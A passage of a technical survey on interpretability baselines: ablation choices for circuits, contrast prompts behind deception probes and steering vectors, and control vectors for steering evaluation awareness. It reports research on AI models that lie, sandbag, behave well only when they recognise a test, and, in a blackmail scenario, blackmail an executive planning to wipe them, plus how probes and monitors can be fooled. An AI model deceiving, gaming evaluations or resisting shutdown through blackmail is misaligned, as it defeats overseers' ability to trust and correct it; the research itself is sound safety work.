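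An auditor usually wants to understand the unaltered model. Suppose she asks whether a component causes a hypothetical model to refuse harmful requests. The component writes 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses with a probability equal to that number. The optimal constant to replace the component's activation then depends on the requests in her dataset.

| Harmful share of dataset | Optimal constant | Average loss | Harmful requests refused after ablation |
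|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1% |

If she uses only harmful requests, the component appears to do nothing, because the constant marks every request as harmful. If she uses realistic traffic, the loss is tiny because harmful requests are rare, even though the model now complies with 99% of them. The component is responsible for every refusal in all three cases. Zero ablation would have shown this each time, but only because zero happens to represent "harmless" in this model.

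Optimal ablation finds the best constant for a given dataset and loss, but the auditor still has to choose both. Here her dataset should mix harmful and harmless requests, and she should report the refusal rate on the harmful ones separately. Miller and colleagues' claim still holds in this form, since the dataset helps define the task even when an algorithm picks the constant.

The tuned constant might also bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, as Li and Janson acknowledge. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. They also do not claim that importance has a single rigorous definition.

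An auditor who wants assurance that a component does *not* matter may need the opposite of optimal ablation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small parts and trains the split so that the model still works when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is wholly or partly removed. To enforce this, the training includes combinations that an algorithm chose to do the most damage. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit's output stays within a set bound over a continuous range of replacement values. In its experiments, circuits found with zero or mean ablation usually failed this test. The proven circuits were of similar size but took more computation to find.

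Auditors also investigate failures, which a low average loss can hide. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce the full model's mistakes. They scored the hand-built "John and Mary" circuit by the logit difference it recovered, where 1 matches the full model, and then counted how often it chose the same name as the model.

| Ablation | Score | Same name when the model was right | Same name when the model was wrong |
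|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

Under optimal ablation, the circuit almost always gave the right name, even on nine in ten of the prompts that the model got wrong, so it explains the model's correct answers but not its errors. Resampling reproduced more of the errors, perhaps partly because it made the circuit less accurate overall. Much of the explanation for the errors was in parts of the model that the circuit had left out. In a follow-up with mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored selected attention heads from those parts. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

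### What benchmarks found

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuits that the same algorithm found using three kinds of ablation. They measured the distance between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, where 0 is best. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored how well the algorithm ranked that circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

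| Ablation used to find the circuit | Distance, GPT-2 names task | Distance, Qwen-2.5 names task | Distance, Qwen-2.5 multiple choice | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation did best in the three distance columns, by a wide margin on GPT-2. But Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual ablation to measure the distances, and they say this result is expected. In the last column, which scores connections against a known answer and needs no ablation, counterfactual ablation did worst. Though that gap is small and comes from a single model, it suggests that the counterfactual circuits led partly because the researchers found and tested them with the same method.

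The benchmark is also only a partial test of Li and Janson's proposal. They tune the constants together with the choice of connections, but Mueller and colleagues tuned the constants separately to save computation.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faithfulness score identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits. They considered a circuit better if it reproduced the model's answers on new prompts more closely or, for the task of completing a span of years, if it gave a later year more often. They then counted the pairs in which the worse circuit had the better score.

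| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions of the circuit for completing a span of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| The hand-built "John and Mary" circuit and edited versions of it | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Circuits that algorithms found, on four tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

Zero ablation did worse than chance on the first task but slightly better than resampling in the second row, so no ranking of the methods holds everywhere. The comparison also favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues used it on the new prompts to decide which circuit was better. Even so, resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in nearly a fifth of the pairs that algorithms produced.

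They attribute these errors to *context distortion*. A circuit's components still receive signals from outside it, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacement signals, not because it reflects how the model normally works. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts they had used for the search and on new ones. They could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so the result shows that distorted signals can cause such errors, but not what share of them. The 96 included 49 of the 50 pairs that had been ranked wrongly under resampling, even though every resampled signal came from a real prompt.

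Researchers have responded to this evidence in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for all its circuit evaluations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses mean ablation. It acknowledges objections that this method can push a model off-distribution and remove variation the model needs, but defends it partly by arguing that it gives more complete circuits than activation patching. By contrast, *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit that runs six checks on each circuit, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

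## Choosing the contrast prompts behind probes and steering vectors

Mean ablation replaces an activation with an average. Researchers also subtract one average activation from another to find a direction that represents a concept, such as deception or harmfulness, and they can use that direction as a probe or steering vector. The prompts used to compute the subtracted average are the baseline, so they affect what the direction contains besides the concept.

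### What the subtraction removes

The simplest way to find such a direction is the *difference of means*. A researcher records activations h at one layer for positive examples, which have the property, and negative examples, which lack it, and computes

v = (average h over positives) − (average h over negatives)

Whatever the two groups share on average cancels out. Whatever differs stays in v, whether or not the researcher wanted it there.

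Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first measures how harmful a request is (the concept), and the second measures how far it is framed as a role-play (the format). The positive examples are harmful role-plays, and their activations average (2,3).

| Negative examples | Their average | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless direct requests | (0,0) | (2,3) |
| Harmless role-plays | (0,3) | (2,0) |

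*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The two directions here have a cosine similarity of (2·2 + 3·0) / (√13 · 2), or 0.55, even though both rows use the same positive examples.

A probe scores a new activation by taking its dot product with the direction. The first direction gives a harmless role-play, (0,3), a score of 9 and a harmful direct request, (2,0), a score of 4. The second gives them 0 and 4, correctly ranking the harmful request higher. The first probe still separates its own training groups perfectly, with scores of 13 and 0, so a test on similar examples would not reveal the problem. Steering with the first direction would also push the model towards role-play.

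Many probes instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. It has the same weakness, since the weights will depend on the format whenever the format helps distinguish positives from negatives.

### Deception probes and their instruction pairs

For the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues studied, the baseline is factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so a probe's input might be "The blue whale is the", without the word that makes the statement true or false.

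The choice of instruction pair explained about 70% of the variation in these probes' performance, while the training facts explained hardly any. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. But they show that two teams could study the same model with the same facts and reach different conclusions about how well probes detect deception, just because they worded the instructions differently.

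The researchers measured performance by *AUC* (area under the curve), which Schwarz also used for harmful requests. Here it is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. On one dataset from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie, the default pair produced an AUC of 0.374. A pair about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. In that pair, the honest instruction is to tell the truth even when it is inconvenient, and the deceptive one is to give the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate.

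An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks responses in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC from 0.374 to 0.626, so much of the improvement to 0.697 came from correcting the order, and less from separating the responses more clearly. But a monitor cannot reverse the default probe's scores everywhere, because the same probe scored 0.984 on a dataset of more straightforward lies.

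Natarajan and colleagues picked the pressure pair after seeing the results. They ran all their deception-specific probes on each dataset and reported the best. Even if all the probes were equally good, the highest score would beat the average by chance. Over ten datasets, the average AUC was 0.689 for the default pair and 0.797 when the best pair was picked for each dataset. A single pair chosen beforehand on separate samples reached only 0.721.

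The probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so its success was not entirely luck. The researchers also generated 16 datasets, each with one known type of deception. The probe designed for that type beat the default in 12 of them but ranked among the top three in only 8. Choosing the contrast in advance seems to help, though less reliably than one would expect from the after-the-fact scores.

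### An intention to deceive or an instruction to deceive

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect types of deceptive intent. They argue that the instructions matter much more than the facts because changing the instructions changes what the model intends, while changing the facts changes only what it talks about.

However, the instructions would matter just as much if the probes were only detecting which instruction the model had received. The training labels record that instruction rather than a decision to lie, because the researchers supplied the response text.

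*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this possibility with inserted responses that made no claim about the fact in question, so none could be a lie. Probes still identified the instruction almost perfectly when the test cases resembled the training cases. When both the cases and the wording were new, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.95. A probe can therefore do well on this kind of contrast without detecting lies.

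One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples fits either account. A prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model answers truthfully when asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The default probe flags the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the prompt calls for deception, but a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth does not flag it.

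Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on control pairs about behaviours such as joking and role-play, and the scores of these probes clustered apart from those of the deception probes. This is some evidence that the deception probes detect more than the presence of an unusual instruction, but they could still be detecting what the instruction asks for.

Disobedience provides a better test. If a model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie, a probe for lying should give a low score and a probe for the instruction a high one. Jayabahu shows how often the two labels agree when the model answers for itself and receives each instruction equally often:

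agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

One Llama model lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. The instruction therefore matched the model's behavior in about 78.5% of cases, and the rest could be used to test whether the probes tracked lying or the instruction. A Gemma model always obeyed, so it provided no such cases. Jayabahu compared obedient and disobedient answers to the deceptive instruction, but only two comparisons had enough of both. Their AUCs were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes did not track lying consistently, at least in this game.

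A deployed model may deceive without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios for the spontaneous case that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The directions for the two kinds of deception overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

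The best probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous cases with 89.3% accuracy, with honest and deceptive cases weighted equally. Probes trained on spontaneous cases reached 93.4%. The gap was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for those trained on spontaneous ones. An instructed contrast may therefore be good enough to detect deception in this model, but not to identify its type.

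### Labels that always agree

Jayabahu calls it *perfect aliasing* when two labels agree on every training example. The training data then cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. In the two-coordinate example, harm and role-play are perfectly aliased when all the harmful examples are role-plays and all the harmless ones are direct requests.

Jayabahu studied aliasing with a game in which a model has a secret bit. The model should tell an ally the bit's true value and a rival the opposite value.

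| Person asking | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model has no reason to lie, the probe may learn to predict the required answer instead of the true bit, because the two are the same in all of these conversations. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUC for one label is exactly 1 minus its AUC for the other.

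For a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the required answer. This suggests that the probe was tracking the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival conversations together, its AUC for the truth was 1.000, so the model's activations still contained information about the truth. The first probe's low AUC therefore does not by itself show that training had taught the model to hide the truth internally.

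The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models in that version deceived reliably.

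Aliasing does not always make a probe fail in this way. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth. The training data does not determine what the probe tracks, and only cases where the labels differ can reveal it. Jayabahu cites the 0.374 from Natarajan and colleagues as a result that can be misread in this way, but does not claim that aliasing caused it.

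Retraining a probe for each condition can also cause confusion, because someone who sees only the retrained scores could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Across 14 wordings of the game's instructions, probes retrained on ally conversations for each wording had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes had perfect AUCs on ally conversations, but on rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

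### Steering towards a meaning or a letter

Aliasing also affects steering vectors. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from multiple-choice questions in which C always means "expected". Steering with it may make the model choose C more often, but the model could be favoring the meaning, the letter, or the bottom row of the list.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated these possibilities using NormBank, a dataset about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They built vectors using the letter A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

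The table shows how much steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the alternative, averaged over four models. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
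| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the last two rows, the vectors still pushed the model strongly towards the original letters but slightly away from the intended meanings. The original test could not have shown this, because in it each letter always went with the same meaning.

Gao and colleagues changed the order of the options and found that the letter mattered more than the row. A component with 15.4% of each vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The effect almost vanished when they built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared.

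The pattern is common but not universal. In the test that also varied the row order, the Qwen model followed meaning more than letters. On another dataset of social judgements, meaning had the larger effect under all five relabellings. A researcher therefore has to run the test for each model and task.

Another check is to test steering vectors on text the model writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The refusal vector made the model choose refusing answers much more often in multiple-choice questions, but had no clear effect on its written replies. The sycophancy vector made written replies more sycophantic without making the model choose sycophantic answers more often.

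*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a steering vector that appeared to repair a model's reasoning. A small Llama model had to say whether a statement followed from a premise ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). It almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and every contradiction wrong.

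The steering vector was the difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. But the correct answers were all on entailment questions and the incorrect ones all on contradictions, so the vector also reflected the difference between the two question types. Applying it only to contradictions raised accuracy to 100%, but applying it to entailment questions lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called most of them contradictions.

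Two further checks support their view that the vector merely promoted a label. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. Steering only at the final answer produced the full improvement, while steering only during the reasoning before it produced none.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without harming the entailment questions, yet they also report perfect accuracy on the full benchmark at three weaker strengths. If those figures are right, weaker steering may have avoided the damage. The collapse at the chosen strength still shows why a vector needs testing on questions the model already answers correctly.

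### Different vectors with similar effects

Steering can succeed even when the contrast did not isolate the right concept. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the model's later layers use the harm coordinate but not the role-play coordinate. Adding (2,3) then has the same effect on the output as adding (2,0), so no test of the output could show which vector came from the better-matched examples. The two would still behave very differently as probes.

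*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general form. Adding a steering vector v with small strength α changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to each coordinate of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n change the logits equally to this approximation. Steering vectors are therefore *non-identifiable* from behaviour alone whenever such an n exists.

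Their experiments support a weaker claim. They compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but classifiers gave the two sets of steered outputs similar scores for traits such as politeness. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much, which is worth ruling out when the cosine similarity is negative.

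Venkatesh and Kurapath also added perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors. Trait scores mostly changed little, but the logits did change, so different vectors can produce similar trait scores without being interchangeable. For formality in a Qwen model, steering moved the logits by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that substituting a random vector would have moved them further, by 57.8. The whole gap is explained by the size of the change, because substituting an unrelated vector of the same length is a change √2 times as large as adding one.

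Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they tested seven formats for the contrast prompts on 36 behaviour datasets, using Llama-2-7B. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet every format had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best.

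Steering moved about a third of individual answers in the wrong direction, which those averages did not show. It worked better on datasets where the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before steering. If the differences point in different directions, their average may not represent a single concept.

### Better contrasts and their limits

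The most direct remedy is to match the format of the positive and negative examples, as in the second row of the two-coordinate table. Schwarz's probes also improved when he trained them on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. But researchers can only match features they have thought of. They can also match too much. If role-play is part of what makes some requests dangerous, a contrast between role-plays won't capture that part of the danger.

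Swapping labels works when the unwanted feature is an answer option. If each meaning, such as "expected", is assigned to A, B and C equally often, the letters cancel out of the average. But the model has to follow each new key, and in Gao and colleagues' checks this happened in only 62 of 72 combinations of model, key and label set. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the correct and incorrect answers by type of question. That would not have worked for their Llama model, which got none of the 4,957 contradictions right, leaving no correct examples to balance with.

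*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies the same idea to deception probes. It proposes training on simple facts, with some instructions that call for a false answer, so that the true answer is not always the one the model was told to give. In these cases, the models assigned the false answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the true and false answers, so the true answer is not always the likely one either. The proposed tests use examples in which the truth tends to conflict with the likely answer, the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or the model's instructions.

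#### Several contexts at once

Sometimes researchers have to use existing data in which concept and context are correlated. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example, 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones are role-plays. The pooled difference of means is (2, 2.7), because the average role-play coordinate is 2.85 for harmful requests and 0.15 for harmless ones. Computing the difference separately for role-plays and for direct requests gives (2, 0) in both cases.

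Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, offer a method for such data called Context-Aided Representation Extraction, or CARE. It allows for the possibility that a model represents the same concept somewhat differently in each context. For an activation h in context z, the score is

score = w₀ · h + w_z · h + b

Here w₀ is a direction shared by all contexts, w_z is a correction for context z that is perpendicular to w₀, and b is a constant. CARE learns w₀ and w_z together. When the context of a new prompt is unknown, a user can use w₀ alone.

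They trained directions for harmful prompts with the same 95% correlation, here between harmfulness and whether a request was direct or disguised by role-play or similar means. They then reversed the correlation, so that most harmful prompts were direct rather than disguised.

| Model and method | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, difference of means | 94.7% | 44.0% |
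| Gemma-2B, CARE shared direction | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15), difference of means | 94.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15), CARE shared direction | 93.6% | 51.5% |

The difference of means scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with it having mostly learned the disguise. CARE did much better on Gemma, but on Qwen it only raised accuracy to about chance. On 400 prompts from a separate dataset, the shared direction for Gemma reached 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for the best method outside the CARE family.

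For toxicity, 65% of the training statements were about LGBTQ people and the rest were about seven other groups. When the test statements focused on each of those seven groups in turn, on a Ministral model, the difference of means averaged 69.4% accuracy and CARE's shared direction averaged 79.0%. The shared direction also had the highest accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons involving groups absent from training.

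CARE requires a context label for every training example, and a cue that accompanies the concept in every context will still end up in the shared direction. Better measurement also does not guarantee better steering. Across all the concepts in the CARE study, including grammar, the difference of means had the strongest steering effect in 11 of 30 settings. Jayabahu found a similar gap between measurement and steering in the secret-bit game. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, the mixed probe detected the truth perfectly, but steering with its direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

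#### A contrast for a stated threat

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation first decide which kind of deception it wants to catch, then write an instruction pair for it and test the probe on matching scenarios. To catch a model hiding its capabilities, the positive examples should involve concealment. The negative examples should include what the monitor must not flag, such as fiction, role-play and sincere mistakes. The organisation should fix the pair before it sees the test scores, and include cases where the model disobeys the instruction, so that the probe cannot score well just by detecting the instruction.

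Even a well-chosen contrast may not produce a usable monitor. On a dataset of *sandbagging*, in which models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, a contrast pair about concealment raised the probe's AUC from 0.518 to 0.657. The improved probe would still rank about one in three pairs of honest and deceptive responses in the wrong order.

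## Choosing control vectors when steering evaluation awareness

To check whether a model's good behaviour in a safety test depends on evaluation awareness, researchers build a steering vector by contrasting tests with ordinary use. They then rerun the test while steering the model's activations away from the test side. If the model behaves worse, evaluation awareness may have caused its earlier good behaviour.

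However, the contrast may have captured other differences between the prompts, as many deception contrasts do, and any steering can disturb a model. Researchers therefore also steer the model by an equal amount with a *control vector*, which should be unrelated to evaluation awareness.

### Subtracting the effect of a control

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs without steering, in 15% when researchers steer it with a target vector that suppresses evaluation awareness, and in 13% when they use a control vector instead. The target vector raises misbehavior by 10 points and the control raises it by 8, so only 2 points of the increase are specific to the target vector.

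A difference of 2 percentage points is hard to measure. With 200 runs per vector, the gap between 15% and 13% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 2,400 runs per vector.

A single control can also mislead, because a different one might have given 4% instead of 13%. Researchers can instead try many controls and count how many change misconduct at least as much as the target does. If the target has a larger effect than all 24 controls, it ranks first among 25 vectors, which would happen by chance 4% of the time.

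Adding runs and controls doesn't help if the controls change the wrong parts of the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, awareness of a test and inclination to refuse. Losing one unit of awareness adds 1 point of misconduct, and losing one unit of inclination to refuse adds 4. The target vector removes two units of each, so it adds 2 + 8 = 10 points, and only the first 2 come from reduced awareness.

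| What the control removes | Misconduct it adds | Effect that seems specific to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| Two units of refusal | 8 | 2 |
| Two units of awareness | 2 | 8 |

Only the second control gives the right answer. The first leaves the effect of refusal in the total, and the third subtracts the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### Steering tests at Anthropic

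Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, is an example of why developers might want such a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin et al., 2026) reports that the model gave no misaligned responses in Anthropic's pre-release safety evaluations, but mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they took some directions from contrast pairs, such as one sentence introducing a fictional scenario and another introducing a real one. They took others from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidate features. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn says they chose features that had become much more prominent during alignment training.

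The steering reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but its effect on behaviour depended on the vector. Hua and colleagues report that one vector eliminated the mentions without changing the rate of misconduct, while another raised it to 8%. The first vector may have stopped the model from mentioning a test that it still recognised. The second may have weakened something besides evaluation awareness. A vector built by contrasting fiction with reality could do this, since a novelist's request is fictional but isn't a test.

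Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a wider set of steered tests, including automated audits, scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, and biology questions. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one result, in which a vector contrasting testing with conversation moderately increased misconduct and reduced mentions of evaluation. The other vectors and random controls had substantially smaller effects on both.

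This is better evidence than the Sonnet result, because there was a control and misconduct rose most under the vector that reduced mentions most. In Anthropic's comparison with unsteered models, the steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. That ranking is not very reassuring, since the other models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the tests.

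How often a model mentions being tested is also an unreliable measure of its awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite figures for two versions of Claude from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A steering vector that reduces mentions may likewise leave the recognition in place.

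### Bookshelves and blackmail in GLM-5

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on the open-weight model GLM-5. They used the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues also studied, in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the results but gives no rates or sample sizes.

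The team steered all the model's layers at once and used tests of mathematics and tool use to check that the model still functioned. They took their main vectors from Anthropic's contrasts between evaluation and deployment. They took the control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to AI or testing. In one pair, a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

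The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led the model to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led it to mention an evaluation often and blackmail no one. Stronger steering did not always strengthen the effect and could reverse it.

This undermines the use of the bookshelf vector as a neutral control. In this model, an increase in blackmail under an evaluation-awareness vector is weak evidence that awareness had been preventing blackmail, because the bookshelf vector could produce a similar increase.

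Results that look reassuring also become less certain. Suppose that suppressing awareness raises misconduct by 8 points, but the same vector also strengthens refusal, which lowers misconduct by 8 points. The model would behave as before, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that its good behaviour did not depend on recognising tests.

Evaluation awareness may still restrain GLM-5. Under the bookshelf vector, the model mentioned tests when it refrained from blackmail, as expected if recognising a test prevented the blackmail. The shelf sentences may have shifted awareness by accident, like the third control in the table above, or the vector may have changed the mentions and the blackmail separately. The blackmail rates are consistent with both explanations.

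According to Smith, the team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more work before anyone relies on such results in a safety claim. The replication covers one model and one scenario, and Anthropic did find a gap between its best vector and its controls in Opus 4.6. Researchers have to measure that gap separately for each model.

The team also tried vectors that left the model aware it was being tested but changed its view of the test's purpose, such as measuring its capabilities rather than its safety. In preliminary results, these vectors worked at least as well as those that suppressed awareness.

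### Random, unrelated and competing controls

Researchers can choose a control that resembles the target vector more or less closely.

| Control vector | What it shares with the target | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Length | Any push of that size would do the same |
| An unrelated topic | Length, and an origin in real sentences | Any contrast between ordinary sentences would do the same |
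| A competing concept | Length, origin and much of the content | The shared content is responsible |

A random control vector is easy to generate but may disturb the model too little. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any given direction. Steering 10 units along it would shift the activation only about 0.16 units along a refusal direction. A vector built from real sentences is more likely to align with directions the model uses, so it can have a much larger effect at the same length.

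Vectors for unrelated topics avoid this problem but may affect safety behaviour directly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) studied vectors for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness and hallucination. Steering with them changed how often *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded, because the vectors overlapped with the refusal direction. Researchers should therefore measure a control's overlap with known safety directions and use controls from many topics.

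#### A competing concept as the control

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a stricter comparison, the *competing-target test*. They applied it to Kantian deontology, which is about whether an act follows the right rule, and act utilitarianism, which is about how much welfare the act brings about. They built each vector by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to apply one framework with its activations under a neutral instruction. Each vector therefore reflects both the request to apply an ethical framework and the choice of framework.

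Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. A vector's *specificity* is the score for its target framework when steering with that vector, minus the score for the same framework when steering with the competing vector. Suppose the Kantian score is 0.30 without steering, 0.36 with the Kantian vector and 0.35 with the utilitarian one. The Kantian vector appears to add 0.06 over no steering, but its specificity is only 0.01. Xu and Sun average specificity over the two frameworks so that neither vector looks specific just because it is stronger overall.

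They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas not used to build the vectors. Specificity stayed below 1/12, their minimum for a useful effect, in all their main experiments. At the stronger of two steering strengths, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in between a twentieth and a third of cases, depending on the model. Asking for a framework in the prompt did clearly separate the two frameworks' scores, raising one and lowering the other, so the models could apply the frameworks and the scoring could tell them apart.

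The similarity of the vectors explains the failure. If two vectors of equal length have cosine similarity c, the part in which they differ makes up (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length. The vectors for the ethical frameworks had cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, so this share was only 5% to 8%. Most of each vector represented the shared request to apply a framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and they did move responses towards their own tones.

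The first experiment used only eight dilemmas, but 24 more gave the same result for the main type of vector. The strongest steering in the main experiments was at most half the size of the natural difference between activations. Steering more strongly with the same vectors still moved both scores in the same direction.

Xu and Sun suggest that an evaluation-awareness vector might also act through something it shares with related concepts. A competing-target test could use real-world scrutiny as the competitor. One vector would come from the contrast between a neutral prompt and a statement that a safety researcher is testing the model. The other would come from the contrast between the same neutral prompt and a statement that a real customer is using the model and a manager will read the conversation.

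If suppressing either concept raised misconduct equally, the model might be responding to observation in general. Such a model may continue to behave well in deployment under visible monitoring. If misconduct rose only when the testing concept was suppressed, the case for evaluation awareness would be much stronger.

### What else an evaluation-awareness vector contains

#### Refusal

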